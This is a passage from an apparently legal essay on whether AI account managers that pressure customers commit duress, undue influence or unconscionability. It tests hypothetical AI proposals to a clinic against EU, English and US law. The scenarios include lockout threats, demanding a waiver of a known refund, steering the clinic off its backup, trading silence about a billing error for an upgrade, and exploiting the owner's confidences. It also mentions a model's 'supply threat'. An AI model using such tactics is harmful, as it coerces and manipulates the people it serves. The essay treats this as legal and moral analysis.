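Article 13 bans personalised prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. If an AI tripled its price for bereaved customers, the company could say it didn't know they were bereaved because only its software held that information. The same problem arises under Australian contract law. The article also wouldn't help the small business owner who paid 190 to recover lost records, because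 that owner isn't a consumer.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. But Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to a digital rights group writing for Tech Policy Press, argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Freshfields' *Navigating the EU’s Digital Fairness Act* reports that the proposal also has rules for AI agents that act on consumers' behalf. These rules could matter a great deal if people start using their own assistants to deal with a company's account manager.

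### What developers tell their models

Some AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these cover a few things the statutes miss. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it does for users, but not turn it against those users. Even if instructed to, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency, threats or exploiting their emotions. Claude should therefore refuse to write a message like the storage company's. The constitution also suggests a test: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

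OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to steer users towards the models' own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. A section added in October 2025 discourages behaviour that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. This should rule out the needier farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Google DeepMind has addressed manipulation mainly as a severe risk from very capable models. Its 2025 safety framework covers systematic changes to people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, not small demands such as one for £10.

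These rules can help before anyone has been harmed, which courts and regulators can't easily do. But models don't always behave as their developers intend, as the early version of Claude Mythos Preview showed with its supply threat. A business can also apply the pressure without the model. It could program its billing system to lock the files at midnight and ask Claude only to tell users, truthfully, what will happen. Claude might reasonably treat that as useful information, since users are better off knowing about the lock.

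Users generally can't sue a developer just because its model broke a published rule, but they may have an indirect route in Europe. Under the directive on unfair practices, it is misleading for a trader to advertise that it follows a code of conduct and then break a firm commitment in that code. This could apply to a company that sold its chatbot by promising that the chatbot never pressures customers. Anthropic's constitution would be harder to use, since much of it describes the character the company hopes Claude will have rather than making firm commitments.

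## One AI service and seven proposals, tested

A small clinic pays 500 a month for an AI account manager that runs its patient records and bookings. Either side can end the contract on 30 days' notice. A rival charges the same price, but moving takes 60 days and costs 8,000. Each day without a system costs the clinic 600 in missed appointments. If the provider ends the contract with proper notice, the clinic will spend 30 days without a system and lose 26,000 in all. If the provider cuts the clinic off tonight, the gap will last 60 days and the loss will be 44,000.

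Suppose the AI makes one of these proposals:

1. Optional feature: the clinic can add automatic patient reminders for 100.
2. Price rise: after 30 days' notice, the clinic pays 900 a month or the contract ends.
3. Overnight demand: the clinic starts paying 900 a month tonight, in the middle of its current term, or the system locks it out.
4. Waiver: the provider gives notice and will renew only if the clinic drops a valid claim for a 20,000 refund. In version (a) the provider honestly believes it owes nothing, and in version (b) it knows it owes the money.
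5. Price rise after steering: the terms are the same as for the price rise, but the AI has spent six months persuading the clinic to give up an older system that it kept as a backup.
6. Report: the clinic buys an upgrade for 200 a month, or the AI tells the regulator about a billing error, which would lead to a fine of 10,000.
7. Three-year plan: the AI urges the clinic's owner, who confides in it daily, to sign up for three years at 650 a month with no right to leave early.

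The table applies the tests from earlier sections. The results are not rulings, and they depend on the assumption that a court would treat the AI's demands as the provider's own. The cost of each outcome is relative to carrying on at 500 a month.

| Proposal | Baseline (what the provider owes) | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Duress | Undue influence | Unconscionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
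| 1. Optional feature | Service at 500 | 0 | 100 | No | No | No |
| 2. Price rise | 30 more days at 500 | 8,400, if the clinic moves in time | 4,800 a year | No | No | Unlikely |
| 3. Overnight demand | 30 more days at 500 | 44,000 | 400 a month | Yes | No | Possible, but not needed |
| 4a. Waiver, honest | 30 more days at 500, and the refund | 26,000 | 20,000 | No | No | Unlikely |
| 4b. Waiver, dishonest | 30 more days at 500, and the refund | 26,000 | 20,000 | England: probably not. US: possible | No | England: unlikely. US: possible |
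| 5. Price rise after steering | 30 more days at 500, and perhaps candid advice | 8,400 (2,000 with the backup) | 4,800 a year | England: no. US: possible | Unlikely | England: unlikely. US: possible |
| 6. Report | A decision about reporting that doesn't depend on the upgrade | 10,000 | 2,400 a year | England: probably. US: possible | England: probably, as the older cases called it | Not needed |
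| 7. Three-year plan | Service at 500, with 30 days' notice | 0 | 5,400, and no early exit | No | Probably | Possible |

### The price rise and the overnight demand

The clinic can avoid both paying 900 indefinitely and losing its system for a month by accepting the new price, starting to move at once and leaving after 60 days. It would pay the old price for the first 30 days and the new one for the next 30, so leaving would cost 8,400. Staying would cost an extra 400 a month, so the move would pay for itself 21 months after the price goes up.

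The price rise is a threat if we measure it against the expectation that the old price will continue, but an offer if we measure it against what the provider owes. English and American courts would probably both accept it. In *Gruver v. Midas*, which Kiener and Patterson cite, an American court found nothing wrongful when a company proposed changes to a franchise agreement and enforced its contractual right to terminate. McGregor, who bases coercion on power and dependence, might still object if the clinic had no other provider to turn to, but here a rival offers the old price.

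If a price 80% above the rival's appears to a court that it may be unconscionable, section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires an American court to let both sides present evidence about the term's commercial setting, purpose and effect. The provider could show, for example, that new rules on health records had raised its costs. California's version of the section covers all contracts, so a clinic there wouldn't have to argue that a rule about goods should extend to software.

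The provider is threatening to break its contract with the overnight demand, as Atlas did when it refused to carry Kafco's baskets. Suing after a lockout would be a poor alternative to paying, because the clinic would lose 44,000 and a court would probably award only 18,000 of it. The provider could have caused the other 26,000 in losses lawfully by giving notice. The clinic also has no time to get a court order before midnight. It should pay, protest in writing and start looking for another supplier.

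The clinic might not gain much by winning, though, because duress restricts how the provider raises its price but not the price itself. The clinic could recover the extra 400 for each month it had paid under the threat, but the provider could then give proper notice and charge 900 from the following month.

### The waiver

The waiver closely resembles the airline's demand in *Times Travel*. On Lord Hodge's approach, the clinic would probably lose even if the provider knew it owed the refund, because giving notice under the contract isn't reprehensible. But according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, the airline's honest belief supported the view that its conduct wasn't reprehensible, and a dishonest provider would lack that support.

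Lord Burrows would also reject the clinic's claim if the provider honestly believed it owed nothing. If the provider knew it owed the money, the clinic would have a good but not certain case under his approach, because it must also show that the provider deliberately created or increased its vulnerability. This provider has only given notice, whereas the airline had also cut the agency's tickets. The clinic could rely on Lord Burrows's comments about Gallaher, which had done nothing to make its customer more vulnerable.

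A provider's belief may fall between honest and dishonest. Suppose its lawyer thinks it has a 30% chance of defeating the refund claim. Lord Hodge cited this kind of legal advice as a reason to avoid a test based on belief. On Lord Burrows's wording, the provider would probably be acting in good faith, because even a weak defence counts as a defence.

The clinic has more arguments under American law. Lord Hodge said in the UK Supreme Court judgment that countries with a general duty of good faith in contract, such as the United States and Canada, might be more open to a claim based on a dishonest demand. It is unclear whether that duty limits an express right to give notice. If it does, the provider's threat is improper under the *Restatement* whatever the terms of the renewal. If it doesn't, the clinic would probably have to show that the provider used its power for illegitimate ends and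 that the resulting exchange was unfair.

Some American decisions help the clinic. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development*, a developer knew that a contractor was in financial difficulty and threatened not to pay unless the contractor accepted a reduced sum. A California appeal court found duress. But the contractor gave in because it needed the unpaid money, as Totem alleged it did in its dispute with Alyeska, whereas the clinic gives in because it needs the service.

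American judges have also disagreed about whether lawful pressure to settle a claim can be duress. In *Mitchell v. CC Sanitation Company*, an insurer may have withheld money from an employer until one of its workers settled his own claim, so that the employer would press him to settle. The employer was free to dismiss him, and a dissenting judge wrote that a threat to do a lawful act is never duress. As the court in *Machinery Hauling, Inc. v. Steel of West Virginia* observed, judges often use words such as "wrongful" or "oppressive" as shorthand for the threats that count as duress, which makes it hard to predict what another court would do.

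If the provider is honest, the clinic is unlikely to win in either country. Businesses often ask people to give up claims in return for something. In *Bennett v. Coors Brewing*, for instance, an American court saw nothing improper in an employer offering a severance package in exchange for a release.

The clinic could also argue that the renewal itself is unconscionable, because the clinic would give up 20,000 for a contract the provider could end 30 days later. Times Travel never made that argument. Lord Burrows noted that the weaker party in almost all the English cases had been an individual with a mental weakness, such as inexperience or confusion in old age. But he thought a company's very weak bargaining position might count too, a possibility the Court of Appeal had recognised in 1985. The clinic would still have to prove culpable exploitation and oppressive terms, and its case would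 be stronger if the provider had stopped the owner from getting advice.

Refusing would cost the clinic 26,000 and complying would cost 20,000, so a sensible owner might choose either. Having that choice probably wouldn't defeat a claim of duress under *Austin v Loral*, because the clinic couldn't get a replacement in time.

The dishonest waiver is the clearest case in the table of English law permitting something that is wrong on a moral account. The provider may stop serving the clinic and may ask it to settle, but it is using the clinic's need for a records system to keep money it knows belongs to the clinic. Kiener and Patterson's account would probably disqualify the provider from enforcing the waiver. Lord Hodge saw no difference in principle between demanding a waiver and demanding a fee. But the owner can compare a 20,000 fee with a rival's price, whereas a claim that the provider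 dishonestly disputes is easy to undervalue.

### Steering the clinic off its backup

The clinic now faces the same choice it would face with an ordinary price rise. Six months earlier, it could have gone back to its old system at a cost of 2,000 in lost time, and it would have refused to pay an extra 4,800 a year. Giving up the backup therefore costs it 2,800 in the first year.

English law would probably not treat this as duress. In *Borrelli* and *The Cenk K*, people manoeuvred someone into giving up a legal claim, and the clinic has no claim to give up. Lord Burrows's test doesn't help either, because he tied bad faith to an existing legal right. A provider can therefore deliberately make a customer dependent and then charge for that dependence, so long as it doesn't lie or break a promise.

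The *Restatement* comes closer to covering this case, through its entry on earlier unfair dealing. Whether the AI dealt unfairly depends on what it said and knew. Pointing out that the clinic was paying twice for the same storage would be good advice, but an American court might well call it unfair if the AI knew that the provider planned to raise the price once the backup was gone. The clinic would also have to show that 900 was an unfair price, probably starting with a comparison to the rival's 500.

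Undue influence is a poor fit, even if the clinic trusted the AI's advice about software. The owner's need for the system readily explains why she agreed to pay 900 to renew. The advice may have influenced her decision to drop the backup, but that decision wasn't a contract with the provider, so there may be nothing for a court to set aside.

The moral objection is stronger than the legal one. Kiener and Patterson's account would probably disqualify a provider whose AI gave the advice as part of a plan to raise the price, but not one that decided to charge more only after the clinic had given up its backup.

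The clinic's position would be much stronger if the AI had promised to hold the price at 500 for a year. Times Travel had a similar argument. At trial it also proved that the airline had broken a collateral contract, meaning a side promise. The judge held that Times Travel couldn't both undo the new agreement and rely on the side promise. It chose to undo the agreement, then lost on appeal, where the only issue was duress. A clinic with a price promise in its chat logs should think carefully before making the same choice.

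### The report to the regulator

The AI may be free, or even obliged, to report the billing error, and it is also free to sell upgrades. The proposal is improper because the AI is selling its silence about the error.

The older English cases involved threats to prosecute, and an honest billing mistake may not be a crime. But Lord Hodge's greater readiness to find duress in non-commercial threats would help the clinic. It wouldn't matter much that the upgrade might be worth 200 a month. In *Kaufman v Gerson* (1904), a woman promised to repay money her husband had misappropriated if the victim didn't prosecute him. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the agreement because the victim had coerced her, even though it was valid in French law and he was asking only for his own money back.

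In the United States, the clinic could argue that the threat is improper under the *Restatement* because it would be a crime, such as extortion, if the provider obtained property by it. The clinic would still need to show that it had no reasonable alternative, and the provider might reply that the clinic could have reported the error itself. Suppose reporting would have reduced the fine to 3,000. The upgrade would cost more than that after 15 months, so a court might decide that the clinic should have reported the error.

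An English court might be more generous to the clinic. English law requires the lack of a reasonable alternative for economic duress, but Lord Burrows described the prosecution cases as threats to people's reputations or emotions, not as economic threats. The threat to the clinic is partly economic, because the owner fears a fine as well as embarrassment, so it isn't clear which rule would apply. The more generous rule seems better here. Owning up is usually the right thing to do, but a court that insisted on it would let the provider keep what it got in exchange for its silence.

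Elhauge, in the University of Chicago Law Review, distinguishes contrived blackmail threats from uncontrived ones. Roughly, a threat is contrived if the person making it would have no reason to carry it out except to support the demand. Elhauge considers contrived blackmail threats always coercive, but argues that uncontrived ones benefit both parties to the deal and harm other people.

If the provider never reports its customers' mistakes, its threat to report the clinic is contrived. If it normally reports every one, buying the upgrade leaves the clinic better off than if the provider had proposed nothing, at the expense of the patients or insurers the clinic overcharged. On Elhauge's view, the clinic then has little reason to complain of coercion, though a court might still refuse to enforce a deal that keeps the error hidden.

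### The three-year plan

The owner can refuse the three-year plan at no cost, because the existing contract continues. The plan is an offer on either baseline, so there is no duress. It is still more likely to fail in court than several proposals that would cost the clinic thousands to refuse, because undue influence doesn't depend on the cost of refusing.

Under *Etridge*, the owner would need to show that she trusted the AI and that the plan calls for an explanation. Trust may be hard to prove, because someone might tell an AI about her divorce every evening and still read its sales messages sceptically. Her case would be stronger if she also relied on the AI for decisions about the clinic, which is quite likely when it runs the bookings and the records.

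The plan costs 5,400 more than three years at the current price and takes away her right to leave. The provider could explain the plan as protection against a price rise. If the price would otherwise go up to 900, the plan would save her 9,000 over three years, and many careful owners would sign. But a court should ask why she expected a rise. If her only reason was that the AI kept warning her about one, the provider would be explaining the transaction by the same influence that she says produced it.

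American law focuses more on how the AI persuaded her. The *Restatement* defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the other party's domination, or whose relationship with the other party justifies assuming that the other party won't act against their welfare. The owner would look for messages in which the AI brought up the plan when she was upset or discouraged her from asking her accountant. Those messages would also help her in England, but the presumption there means she might win without them.

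The plan could be unconscionable if the AI used what it knew about the owner's state of mind to sell it to her. She would struggle to show this on the figures alone in England, where paying 30% more for a fixed price is probably a hard bargain rather than an oppressive one.

### One changed fact

Each of these results could change if a single fact were different.

| Proposal | Changed fact | Likely result |
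|---|---|---|
| 1. Optional feature | The feature is a tool for exporting records that the clinic already pays for | A threat, and possibly duress |
| 2. Price rise | The contract fixes the price at 500 for another year | Duress |
| 3. Overnight demand | The clinic is three months behind on its bill, and the contract allows suspension | No duress |
| 4a. Waiver, honest | The AI falsely promised an unconditional renewal until it was too late to move | England: possibly duress |
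| 4b. Waiver, dishonest | The clinic can't afford to move without the refund | England: probably duress |
| 5. Price rise after steering | The AI made a binding promise to keep the price at 500 for a year | Duress, or a claim for breach of the promise |
| 6. Report | The AI will report the error whether or not the clinic upgrades | No duress |
| 7. Three-year plan | The plan costs 450 a month | No presumption of undue influence |

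The change to the dishonest waiver comes from the clinic's finances, since the provider says and does the same things as before. Times Travel had signed because it needed the tickets, not the unpaid commission. Suppose the clinic, by contrast, has 3,000 in the bank and needs 8,000 to move. The provider's failure to pay the refund now helps stop it from leaving. Withholding that money is a breach of contract, so the clinic could argue that the pressure was unlawful and avoid Lord Hodge's strict test for lawful acts. The judge in *The Cenk K* accepted that a past unlawful act can amount to illegitimate pressure. The clinic would have to prove that the missing money made the difference. An email from the owner saying "we can't leave until you pay us back" would be good evidence, especially if the AI read it the day before giving notice.
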